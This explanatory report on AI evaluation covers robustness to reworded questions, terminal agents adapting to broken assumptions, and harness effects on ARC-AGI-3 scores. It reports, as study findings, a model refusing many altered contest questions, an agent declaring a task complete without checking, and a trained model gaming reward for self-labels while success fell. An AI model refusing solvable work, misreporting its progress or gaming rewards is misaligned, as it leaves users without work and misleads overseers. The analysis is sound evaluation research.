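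Added difficulty can look like distraction here too. In *CLEAR* (2026), the "distractors" are wrong options in multiple-choice medical questions. On one set of questions, GPT-5.2 scored 92.2% with one wrong option and 84.0% with three. Part of that drop comes from fewer lucky guesses. If the model knew 84.4% of the answers and guessed the rest, it would score 92.2% with two options to choose from and 88.3% with four. The extra options misleading the model would then account for the remaining drop of about four points.

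Changing the text of a question still lowers some models' scores. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 such changes to problems from the AIME, a difficult American school contest. Most leading models' scores held up well, while open-weight reasoning models had average drops of up to 54%. Claude was the exception among the leading models because it refused many of the altered questions. A refusal earns no marks, but it isn't evidence that the model couldn't have solved the problem.

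Average scores can also hide changes in individual answers. A model that scores 94% on two versions of a test may miss different questions each time, so its results could differ on up to 12% of the questions. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) measures this by checking whether a model gives the same answer to equivalent wordings of a problem. Because models vary somewhat even when the wording is repeated exactly, the paper compares consistency across wordings with consistency across repeats. Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model, was 12.9 points less consistent across wordings.

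Models may fail to reject a question that an alteration has made impossible. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) asked models to calculate the bending that remains in a beam after unloading. In the flawed versions, the load was more than the beam could carry without collapsing, so the right response was to reject the question. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 rejected 3 of 20 flawed questions in one run and none of the same 20 the next day. When the researchers spelled out the assumptions, it rejected 5. On a newer set of 20 flawed questions that stated the assumptions from the start, it rejected 14. It rejected 18 when the questions also asked for three quantities that did have valid answers, although the researchers had expected these extra requests to make it less likely to object.

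Opus 5 never rejected a sound beam in these runs, so its objections were not random. Clearer wording made only a modest difference on the original beams, so most of the improvement must come from some other feature of the newer beams, which the experiment doesn't identify. An engineer can't assume that the model will detect an impossible load on one design because it detected one on another, and when it misses one, it may return a figure for a beam that would already have collapsed.

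## Do AI agents adapt when their surroundings change?

Altered exam questions don't test whether a model can revise its plan when something goes wrong partway through a job. This ability matters most for agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions and see the result of each one. An agent that updates a website may issue thirty commands, each of which depends on an assumption about the computer, such as that a folder exists or that a program accepts a certain option. If an assumption is false, the agent has to discover this and find another way to finish the job.

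### A paddle moved by a few pixels

The game-playing networks of the 2010s could be very bad at adapting to changes in a game. Researchers had used reinforcement learning to train neural networks on Atari games, sometimes to a human level. In Breakout, one of these games, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, trained networks on the standard game with A3C, a leading method, then tested them on altered versions without further training. With the paddle a few pixels higher, the networks scored 0.6 points on average, or 11.1 if they received labels for the objects on the screen. Kansky and colleagues' own system, the Schema Network, scored 41.4.

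An A3C network learns which action to take for a given screen image. A Schema Network learns rules of cause and effect, such as what happens when the ball hits the paddle, and plans with them. Those rules still hold when the paddle is moved, but the link A3C learned between images and actions may not.

The comparison has weaknesses. Kansky and colleagues give no A3C score for the standard game, so we can't calculate an adaptation gap, and part of the low score may come from poor training. They were also promoting a rival method.

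Another of their experiments suggests that varying the game during training isn't enough on its own to fix this. The player lost a point for hitting bricks of certain colours. Both systems trained on layouts with these harmful bricks in random places, then were tested with all of them on one side. The Schema Network tended to aim for the other side, while A3C showed no preference. During training, aiming at either side had probably earned about the same score because the harmful bricks were scattered, so the systems had little reason to learn to aim by colour.

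Language models start with much broader experience than these networks, because their training text describes many programs and how they fail. Whether they adapt better therefore needs a separate test.

### Breaking an assumption on purpose

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, tested language-model agents that work in a terminal, a window in which the user types commands to a computer. They built a pipeline called AGNI, which takes an existing task and changes the computer so that a method that used to work no longer does. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 carries out each step:

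1. It attempts the original task eight times. The pipeline keeps the task if at least one attempt succeeds.
2. It lists what the attempts took for granted although the instructions never promised it, for example that a certain folder accepts new files.
3. It proposes changes that would make one of these assumptions false. A change may affect what the agent sees, which tools it has, what it has permission to do, or how the computer responds.
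4. It builds the changed version and writes a new solution. The pipeline keeps the version only if the new solution works and the original one fails.
5. It attempts the changed task eight times. At least one attempt must succeed, every successful attempt must show that the agent dealt with the change, and no attempt may cheat the grader.

The instructions and the standard for success stay the same, and nobody tells the agent about the change. The fourth step excludes changes that leave the original solution working. The fourth and fifth steps together also exclude impossible tasks, because failing one would not show whether an agent can adapt.

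One task asks the agent to read a spreadsheet of three software releases and create one settings file for each. In the changed version, the column headings appear again between the second and third releases, so a script that skips only the top row will create a fourth settings file from the headings. Singh and colleagues describe two runs by GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. Both runs produced four files. In one, the agent read the spreadsheet, found the extra row and rebuilt the files correctly. In the other, it blamed a blank line without checking, tried to delete a file that didn't exist, saw that there were still four files and declared the task complete.

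### How much success survives the change

The final sets contain 140 pairs of tasks from a collection called Endless Terminals, 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2. Seven models attempted each task five times. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts on the original tasks, then on the changed tasks, with the adaptation gap in brackets.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2 | TB-Lite | Endless Terminals |
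|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88.8 → 79.7 (9.1) | 93.2 → 71.7 (21.5) | 97.0 → 74.5 (22.5) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 75.9 → 46.6 (29.3) | 65.0 → 39.5 (25.5) | 94.5 → 61.9 (32.6) |
| Kimi-2.6 | 73.8 → 61.4 (12.4) | 83.6 → 58.3 (25.3) | 92.7 → 74.7 (18.0) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.0 → 54.0 (12.0) | 70.2 → 49.3 (20.8) | 89.4 → 74.2 (15.1) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28.0 → 13.3 (14.7) | 52.7 → 17.6 (35.1) | 78.6 → 29.4 (49.2) |
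| Grok-4.20 | 40.0 → 16.6 (23.4) | 48.3 → 16.6 (31.7) | 71.9 → 35.5 (36.4) |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 21.1 → 6.9 (14.3) | 32.4 → 10.3 (22.1) | 64.5 → 23.6 (40.9) |
| Average | 56.2 → 39.8 (16.5) | 63.6 → 37.6 (26.0) | 84.1 → 53.4 (30.7) |

Every model did worse on the changed tasks in every set. The ranking of the models also changed. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini beat Moonshot's Kimi-2.6 by 1.8 points on the original tasks but lost to it by 12.8 points on the changed ones. The same reversal occurred on Terminal-Bench 2. Someone who chose between these two models by their scores on the original tasks would have picked the one that coped less well with change.

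That reversal may be partly due to how Singh and colleagues selected the tasks. They wanted a mix of easy, medium and hard changes, and judged difficulty partly by how much each change hurt GPT-5.4-mini's performance. This guaranteed that the tasks would include changes that GPT-5.4-mini in particular handled badly, which could enlarge its gap relative to Kimi's. GPT-OSS-120B and Grok-4.20 also swapped places on Endless Terminals, but the final difference was only six points on 140 tasks, and they did not swap on TB-Lite.

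The models also ran at different reasoning settings, with GPT-5.4-mini at high effort, Kimi at its default and Grok without extended reasoning. More effort often helped. On the changed Endless Terminals tasks, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 41.5% of the time at low effort and 61.9% at high effort. GPT-OSS-120B reached 35.3% at high effort, almost the same as Grok. Kimi did best at medium effort, and its success on changed tasks fell from 74.7% to 70.8% at high effort.

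The pipeline keeps only changes that break the original solution, so an average gap of 30.7 points doesn't mean that an agent fails an extra 31% of the time whenever somebody updates its software. The pipeline also builds the changes from GPT-5.5's assumptions, but these mattered to the other models too, which ran into the changed part of the computer in at least 90% of their attempts. GPT-5.5 did have an advantage, though, because the set contains only tasks it had solved at least once.

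Each task contains one planned change, and an agent had at most 32 turns, so the results are weak evidence of how agents handle work that lasts for days while several things change. Singh and colleagues tested no Claude or Gemini models and nothing as recent as GPT-6 Astra. They also report no results for people, who would presumably lose some points if they relied on the same assumptions. Without knowing how many, we can't say whether losing 22.5 points is a lot.

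### Telling the agent what has changed

An agent might fail a changed task because it doesn't find out what changed, or because it can't complete the task even when it knows. To separate these, Singh and colleagues ran a third version, in which the instructions state the change but don't explain what to do about it. If P_base, P_novel and P_disc are the success rates on the original, changed and disclosed versions, the adaptation gap is P_base − P_novel, and two further measures follow:

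disclosure gain = P_disc − P_novel

recovery fraction = disclosure gain / adaptation gap.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of the original tasks and 60% of the changed ones, but on 81% of the changed ones when told about the change. The gap is 30 points and the disclosure gain is 21, so the recovery fraction is 21/30, or 70%. On Endless Terminals, the recovery fraction averaged 71.7% across the seven models and ranged from 59.2% to 82.1%. An operator who knows about a change in advance can apparently avoid much of the drop in success by telling the agent about it.

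Records of the agents' runs suggest that failing to notice the change is not the usual reason they fail. Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label each step of each run. An agent *recognised* a change if it treated the evidence as unexpected, *diagnosed* it if it identified the cause well enough to guide a response, and *revised* its strategy if a new method got past the obstacle. The table shows how many runs on the changed tasks reached each stage for two of the models.

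| Stage | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised | 77.5% | 47.1% |

GPT-5.5 and Grok recognised changes equally often. After recognising a change, GPT-5.5 nearly always produced a working revision, while Grok did so in about six runs out of ten. Grok's main difficulty was finding the cause. This helps explain why telling an agent what changed recovers so much of its performance, since it gives the agent most of the diagnosis.

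The changes that caused no error message could make even GPT-5.5 fail. In one task, the agent counts the lines containing words such as "ERROR" in some log files. The changed version stores the same text in a different encoding, so an ordinary search returns zero. In one run, GPT-5.5 found the zeros suspicious, repeated the search, and then reported that the words were absent. GPT-5.4-mini, in one of its runs, inspected the raw contents of the files, identified the encoding and got the counts right.

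### When a bigger gap is not worse adaptation

Singh and colleagues also tested whether training improves adaptation. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, using GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards a model for attempts that do better than its other attempts at the same task. One copy trained only on ordinary tasks. Others trained on an equal mix of ordinary and changed tasks, where the changed tasks were either versions of the ordinary ones or unrelated to them. Another copy trained on ordinary tasks with ECHO, a method that also teaches the model to predict what the terminal will print. None of the test tasks appeared in the training.

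| Training | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Adaptation gap | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 | 20% |
| Ordinary tasks, GRPO | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 | 20% |
| Ordinary tasks, ECHO | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 | 38% |
| Mixture, unrelated tasks, GRPO | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 | 49% |
| Mixture, same tasks in both forms, GRPO | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 | 49% |

After ordinary GRPO training, the gap grew from 29.2 to 45.8 points, which sounds as though the model had become much less adaptable. But the last column, which divides success on changed tasks by success on original ones, barely moved. It was 7.1/36.3 before the training and 11.1/56.9 after it, both close to 20%. If r is the share of success that survives a change, then

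gap = P_base × (1 − r).

When r stays the same, the gap is proportional to the success rate on the original tasks. A model that solves only 5% of the original tasks can have a gap of at most 5 points, however badly it adapts.

This allows three very different but accurate headlines about the same training run: the gap grew by 57%, success on changed tasks grew by 56%, and the share kept didn't change. Readers who want to know how often the agent will succeed after a change need the second column of figures, while those who want to know whether training made success more durable need the last one. However, the share becomes erratic when success is rare. A model that solves 2% of original tasks and 1% of changed ones also keeps half its success, but one extra lucky run could change that figure a great deal. Reporting both success rates is safest, since readers can calculate the gap and the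 share from them.

Training on changed tasks raised the share to about 49%, a much larger improvement than ordinary GRPO training produced, without lowering success on the original tasks. Models can also improve without training on changed tasks, since the ECHO copy never saw one in training and still kept 38%. Learning to predict the terminal's output may have taught the model more about how the computer responds, much as the Schema Network's rules described how the ball and paddle behave, although Singh and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

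It is unclear how general the improvement is. AGNI generated the changes in both the training and the test, so the model may have learned what sort of obstacle the pipeline tends to create. On TB-Lite, which comes from a different source, success on changed tasks rose from 2.7% after ordinary training to 4.1% and 5.0% after the two mixtures. But the model still failed at least 95% of the time, and AGNI generated those changes too. A stronger test would use changes that people had collected from real software updates.

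Singh and colleagues improved the results further by training a copy of the model to label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. It succeeded on 37.9% of changed tasks. Rewarding the labels worked less well. One scheme gave the model extra credit if it followed a failure with a "diagnose" or "revise" label and then tried new fixes. The model then used those labels soon after 88.2% of failures, up from 31.5%, but its success on changed tasks dropped to 25.1%. The scheme checked labels and commands but not whether a diagnosis was correct. This is another example of Goodhart's law, and a reason not to accept an agent's description of its own behaviour as evidence that it adapts.

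### Telling revision from repeated guessing

An agent can also get past an obstacle without learning anything from it. Suppose an agent tries random workarounds, each with a 20% chance of working. The chance that at least one of ten works is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Another agent reads the error message, finds the cause and corrects it on the second attempt. The two would have similar success rates if allowed ten attempts, but with only two, the guesser would succeed 36% of the time. For this reason, *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* recommends fixing the number of attempts and the amount of computing, or at least reporting them.

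A tight limit still can't distinguish a revision from a lucky guess in a single run. The paper's more direct test is to change the evidence and see whether the agent's decisions change to match. It describes the expected chain as

ΔE → ΔZ → ΔB,

where Δ means a change, E is the evidence available to the agent, Z is a decision that the evaluator can observe, such as a plan or a command, and B is what the agent does afterwards. Z has to be observable because nobody can directly inspect what an agent believes.

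The cleanest comparison starts several copies of an agent from the same point in the same run. The paper illustrates this with an ARC-AGI-3 game where the player moves a purple object using two handles, one white and one grey. Suppose the agent has concluded that only the white handle can move. One copy then observes the handles swap roles, which contradicts that conclusion. A second observes the white handle move as expected, a third observes an irrelevant event, and a fourth observes nothing new. If the agent revises its conclusions in response to evidence, only the first copy should revise its conclusion about the grey handle, and its later moves should use the new rule. If all four copies start trying different things, the agent is searching rather than responding to the evidence.

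Evidence that an agent adapts is more convincing when its response is relevant, specific and consistent. Suppose an agent is saving a set of reports when a notice appears that the folder no longer accepts files. The response is *relevant* if the agent reacts to this notice but ignores one about the printer. It is *specific* if the agent changes where it saves the reports but not what they contain. It is *consistent* if the agent does something similar in comparable cases, so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky run. Evaluators should write down the response they expect before they see what the agent did, because almost any change in behaviour can look sensible in hindsight.

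The same reasoning applies to across-task adaptivity, where the evaluator changes the task instead of adding evidence. The change can be concept-preserving, which alters the task's appearance but keeps the rule that solves it, or concept-changing, which alters the rule. In the first of the paper's three example grid puzzles, coloured cells drop down their columns. The second adds a grey background but keeps the rule, so a solver that has learned the rule should carry on using it. In the third, cells that touch each other have to move down together as one object, so the solver should change what it does. Testing only concept-preserving changes would favour a system that ignores everything new, while testing only concept-changing ones would favour a system that changes its behaviour for no reason. Evaluators should therefore test both and report the results separately.

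*Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* proposes these tests but reports no results from running them on models. Singh and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They counted a step as a retry if the agent repeated a method that had failed or changed it only superficially. GPT-5.5 did this in 9.8% of its runs on changed Endless Terminals tasks, and Grok in 40.7%. After one retry, Grok's next step was another retry 45% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.5. Working revisions also led to success more often if a diagnosis came first. For Grok, the success rate was 64% with a diagnosis and 20% without one.

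These figures fit the idea that understanding an obstacle is better than guessing at it, but they don't prove it. Obstacles that are easy to diagnose are probably also easy to overcome, which would produce the same pattern. Another problem is that GPT-5.5 assigned the labels, including those for its own runs. An experiment could avoid the first problem by copying a run just before the agent reads the decisive error message and giving each copy a different message, so that every copy faces the same task.

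### Help that agents pass over

Singh and colleagues mention about ten other studies from 2026 that disturb an agent's tools, files or working conditions. In most of them, the researchers chose the kinds of disturbance in advance, such as removing a tool or changing how a tool takes instructions. This makes the tests easier to repeat, but a given disturbance may not affect the method an agent happens to use. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) instead added unexpected help, placing a complete solution to the task where the agent was likely to come across it.

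In Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, the solution was a file in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday jobs such as handling messages and calendars, it was a command described as giving the complete solution. Engländer and colleagues recorded how often the solution appeared on the agent's screen, and how often the agent then opened or ran it.

| Benchmark | GPT-OSS-120B: saw it | GPT-OSS-120B: used it | GLM-4.7: saw it | GLM-4.7: used it |
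|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 81.2% | 37.1% | 78.6% | 49.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 98.2% | 17.4% | 53.4% | 5.9% |
| AppWorld | 97.5% | 0.5% | 100.0% | 0.3% |

All the percentages are shares of total runs, so on Terminal-Bench, GLM-4.7, an open-weight Chinese model, used the solution in about 63% of the runs in which it saw it. The claim that agents ignore what they find is therefore too broad for that case, though it fairly describes the results on the other two benchmarks. Renaming the file made little difference. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-OSS-120B opened a file called "SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST" in only 7% of runs, although its name appeared in 95%.

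An agent might have a good reason to ignore a file containing the solution, since copying the answer could be cheating and an unexplained file could be a trap. To check this, Engländer and colleagues had GLM-4.7 classify the agents' written reasoning in runs where they saw the solution but didn't use it. GLM-4.7 classified none of these runs as ones where the agent suspected a trap, and under 5% as ones where the agent preferred its own approach. Usually the agents didn't mention the solution in their reasoning, or mentioned it only in passing. These results make both explanations less likely but don't rule them out, because written reasoning can omit things that influenced a decision.

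The agents could use the solution when they attended to it. GPT-OSS-120B normally succeeded on 55.9% of the Terminal-Bench tasks with a planted solution. When instructed to find and run the file, it succeeded on 81.7%. In another version, the testers sent a message as soon as the file appeared, asking whether anything the agent had seen might be relevant. This raised the share of runs in which the agent used the file from 37.1% to 53.3%. The comparison resembles the branching test because the prompt to reflect was the only change, but the runs didn't start from a shared history.

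These results differ from those of Singh and colleagues, whose GPT-5.5 and Grok agents recognised a change in about 80% of runs. Much of the difference is probably due to the kind of surprise each study used. A broken assumption usually stops the agent's plan from working, but an agent can overlook a planted solution without consequence. The log files that returned zeros are more like a planted solution, since the search ran normally and only its result was wrong. So an agent may respond well to error messages and still miss information that contradicts its plan without causing an error. The two studies also used mostly different models, and those tested by Engländer and colleagues were not among the strongest available by late 2026.

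An agent's tools and training also affect whether it investigates what it finds. Adding a dedicated file-editing tool raised GPT-OSS-120B's success on SWE-bench Verified with planted solutions from 46.9% to 50.9%, but cut its use of those solutions from 17.4% to 11.3%. Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents with the tool start editing by habit before they have looked around. Narrow training had a similar effect. One copy of a model was trained only on AppWorld tasks, and another on a broader range of terminal tasks. The narrowly trained copy did better on ordinary AppWorld tasks, succeeding in a single attempt 43.8% of the time, against 34.7% for the other copy. But with planted solutions and ten attempts at each task, it used the solution at least once on 26.9% of tasks, against 41.5% for the other copy.

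The position paper *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) offers a general explanation for findings like these. It argues that current agents explore by varying how they draw from a fixed range of responses, whereas a curious agent would build a model of its surroundings, improve it with each observation and use it to choose what to do next. One result from Engländer and colleagues fits this well. They found that changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are, had almost no effect on how often the agent used the planted solution.

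The argument seems too strong, though, as a description of all current agents. An agent's next command depends on everything it has read during the run, so its range of likely responses can change even though its training doesn't. When GPT-5.4-mini found an unfamiliar encoding in the log files and switched to a method that could read it, it used an observation to correct a false assumption. Singh and colleagues' evidence suggests that the better agents often do this when they are blocked. Engländer and colleagues tried three times to train agents to use unexpected help more often, and failed each time.

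## How much of the adapting is done by people and software around the model?

Adding one file-editing tool to GPT-OSS-120B changed how often it repaired software and how often it used what it found, although the model stayed the same. A score therefore measures a model together with its harness, its adaptation budget and the preparation its developers gave it. When a system copes with something new, any of these may be the reason. A product isn't adaptable if an engineer has to adapt it to every new task by writing new software.

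The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of games without instructions. ARC Prize ran the same OpenAI model on the same games with two harnesses and got very different scores.

### Scores from March to September 2026

ARC Prize tests leading models on its Semi-Private set, 55 games that it keeps from the public but has to send to the companies' servers during a test. The table gives their scores with the standard harness. The launch scores come from The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the next two from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the June score from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

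| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March (launch) | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| March (launch) | GPT-5.4 | 0.26% |
| March (launch) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% |
| March (launch) | Grok-4.20 | 0.00% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Spring | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| By late July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

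ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that a short testing window left time to test Opus 5 at only one reasoning setting, "high". Astra scored 62.7% at a higher setting, "max", and 54.8% at "high", so 54.8% is the fairer figure to compare with Opus 5's score.

The test also changed during these months. At launch, according to The Decoder, the human baseline for each game was the second-best of ten players. By September ARC Prize was using the median player among those who finished a level, which is easier to match. Suppose the second-best player needs 10 actions, the median player 20 and a model 40. Under the squared formula, the model would score (10/40)², or about 6%, by the old rule and (20/40)², or 25%, by the new one. But even a fourfold increase would raise the best launch score to only about 1.5%. ARC Prize's June announcement also links to a new default prompt that explicitly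 invites models to carry information from one move to the next, so the "standard" harness has changed slightly too.

Anthropic and Google have since released models including Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon. Hindustan Times compares both with Astra on programming, business and science benchmarks but gives no ARC-AGI-3 score for either.

### Retained reasoning and compaction

GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark puzzled OpenAI, because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the standard harness.

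A reasoning model writes private reasoning before each action, and the harness discarded that reasoning after every move. Suppose the model works out that a certain key turns a wheel, and plans five moves with it. On the second move, it can see a record of earlier moves and any brief notes it left, but not the plan or the thinking behind it, so it has to work out much of the game again. With *retained reasoning*, the software passes the earlier private reasoning back to the model with each new screen.

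The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A screen has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the history could hold only about 42 screens. *Compaction* replaces a long history with a summary, which loses detail but can keep a fact from screen 3 that the model needs on screen 90. If the model forgets what a key does, it can't always look that up and may have to use an extra action to rediscover it, which lowers its score.

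On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness. With both settings on, it scored 38.3% and wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates from gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%. By that estimate, GPT-5.6 Sol went from about 35 points below the average tester to about 10 points below, with no change to the model. *When the harness decides success* (2026) points out that OpenAI reported only the combined effect of the two settings, so its figures can't show how much each contributed.

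OpenAI had an obvious interest in the result, but the explanation is plausible and fits other evidence. *When the harness decides success* describes LOCA-bench, which gives an agent more material to handle without changing the meaning of the task. Agents do worse as the material grows, and better context management recovers much of the loss. The paper also cites a study of programming agents in which managing the history helped mainly by keeping it from overflowing. Letting the agent recover text deleted from the history did not make it more accurate.

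The 38.3% doesn't belong in the table above because it comes from the public games. ARC Prize describes these as harder than the Semi-Private games in its testing policy, but in its June announcement it had said they were designed to be easier. They were easier for GPT-5.6 Sol, at least, which scored 13.3% on them and 7.8% on the Semi-Private set with the official harness.

### Two sets of scores for GPT-6 Astra

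When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize tested it with the standard harness and with a second one called the Provider Adapter, which uses OpenAI's own features for keeping private reasoning and compacting long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the Semi-Private scores and the cost of each run at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
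|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

ARC Prize runs each test only once, so the differences of a point or two among the Provider Adapter's scores probably mean little, but the difference between the two harnesses is far too large to be luck. Astra did almost as well with reasoning effort set to "none" as at "max" when it used the Provider Adapter, but effort mattered a great deal with the standard harness, perhaps because a model that thinks hard before every move can reconstruct some of what it has lost.

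The scores at "none" are the strangest. If "none" really switches off private reasoning, the Provider Adapter had none to keep, yet the score still rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. Most of that gain would then have to come from how the adapter handles the visible history. Oddly, Astra also did twice as well at "none" as at "low" with the standard harness. Perhaps at "none" the model did its thinking in visible notes, which the harness keeps, while at "low" it thought privately and lost the results. Comparing the notes in the two sets of runs would test this.

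The budget was not fixed either. ARC Prize's testing policy caps each run at $10,000, but all twelve of Astra's runs and the June run of Opus 4.8 cost more. A model held to the cap could score lower just because the money ran out.

At "max" effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize now reports that once a leading model understands a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected people to keep an advantage in efficiency even after models learned to finish the games. The run was more expensive than human testers, at about $315 a game. ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

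### Which harness gives the right score?

ARC Prize defends the standard harness as a way to give every model the same minimal interface. If each model ran with its own company's memory software, a difference in scores could come from the software. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games using only the notes it chooses to keep. Choosing them well is a skill. A nurse at the end of a shift has to decide what the next nurse will need to know, and may write a poor handover despite knowing the patients well.

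On the other hand, OpenAI uses retained reasoning and compaction in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming agent, so the Provider Adapter is closer to what customers get. It was also cheaper at every level of effort. In the cases Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens, the units in which models read and write text, with the Provider Adapter. Developers with access to these features would have little reason to turn them off.

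Human players also remember their own thoughts from one key press to the next. A human equivalent of the standard harness would be a relay in which a new person makes each move, with a record of recent moves and any notes the earlier players left. The relay would probably play worse than one person, and the human baseline comes from people who played alone, so the comparison with people seems fairer with the Provider Adapter.

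A shared interface can also treat companies unequally. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize had been using an older OpenAI-style interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had. If it had, part of Opus 5's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol in July came from the interface. Chollet replied that the official tests exclude harnesses built for the benchmark but can allow general settings open to every user. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses and labels them.

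Retained reasoning and compaction preserve what the model has worked out. They contain no information about the games, and nobody has to change them for a new one. The 37-point gap between Astra's best scores therefore doesn't come from people adapting the system to the games. The standard scores are the right ones for comparing models, and the Provider Adapter scores are the right ones for judging whether the product can learn a new game of this kind.

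Even a score of 99.9% applies only to games of this kind. ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". The games follow fixed rules and have definite goals, and ARC Prize says they do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

### Harnesses that contain part of the solution

Other harnesses do contain knowledge of the task. Before the launch, a team at Duke University built one that let a model run Python code to search its own history of moves. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, it solved all three games then public with about as many actions as people needed. The Decoder reports that with a hand-crafted harness from this collaboration, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Two games are a small sample, but a gap that wide suggests that the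 builders had supplied most of what the model needed for the familiar game.

Similar software can also leave the adapting to the model. ARC Prize ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that gives a model a protected workspace for writing and running code. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program for finding its way, then added one for combat, one to predict the guards' patrols, and one to check its predictions against the screen. If a person had written those four programs in advance, the person would have done the adapting. ARC Prize still credits the results to the model and its tools together, because the human testers could not run code.

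Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, used PRO-LONG's method with Claude Opus 5. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* compares the result with the model's official 30.16% and concludes that a great deal of intelligence goes unused without a harness. The agent wrote 734 scripts for 25 games, or about 29 a game, so it did much of the work itself. But Strands Agents reported the score itself, and its 25 games match the size of the public set, while the 30.16% comes from the Semi-Private games. Anyone can study the public games and adjust a harness until it beats them. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* warns that it can't verify self-reported scores like this one. Running the same harness on the Semi-Private games would show how much of the improvement carries over.

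A model can also receive the solution as text. Agno, another maker of agent software, had GPT-5.6 Sol play the public games and write notes on them. Agno reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash, a smaller model from Google, scored 37.33% by itself and up to 96.42% with those notes. This is a sensible way to use an expensive model once and a cheap one many times, but the higher score is poor evidence that Gemini 3.7 Flash can work out a new game, since GPT-5.6 Sol had already worked out the games being tested.

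More help from people does not always raise a score. ARC Prize (2026) announced the first-round winners of a contest that tests open-source systems on hidden games, after the round closed on 30 June. Tufa Labs, which came first with a small open-weight model that writes its own code, found that hand-crafted tools made the model play worse. The third-placed entry included code for proposing several actions and choosing between them, but did best with all of it switched off. Its author also found that results on the public games did not reliably predict results on the hidden ones, which is another reason for caution about the 99.95%.

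A harness may raise a score mainly by spending more on each question. *ARC Prize 2025* describes one from the company Poetiq that has a model propose a solution to an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, then check and improve it in repeated rounds. The harness raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31, or about 38 times as much. The method also worked with Claude Opus 4.5, so it isn't specific to one model. But it relies on the solved examples that come with each puzzle, which the software can check an answer against. Using it for a task without such examples, such as writing legal letters, would first require another way to check the results.

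### Practice for one kind of test

Developers can also do some of the adapting before the test by training a model on the test's format. *ARC Prize 2025* calls this a new form of overfitting. Hidden questions give little protection against it if they closely resemble the public ones, because a reasoning model can learn the puzzles' general style and then adapt a little further to each new one. Similarly, a person who has solved a thousand sudokus can solve a new one quickly but may be no quicker at an unfamiliar kind of puzzle.

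The report's example is the first two ARC tests. Gemini 3 Deep Think used their colour code unprompted, but the report gives no estimate of how much such familiarity helped. ARC Prize compares scores on public and Semi-Private games because a narrowing gap may mean that the hidden questions have leaked. But that check would probably miss practice with the format, which should raise both scores.

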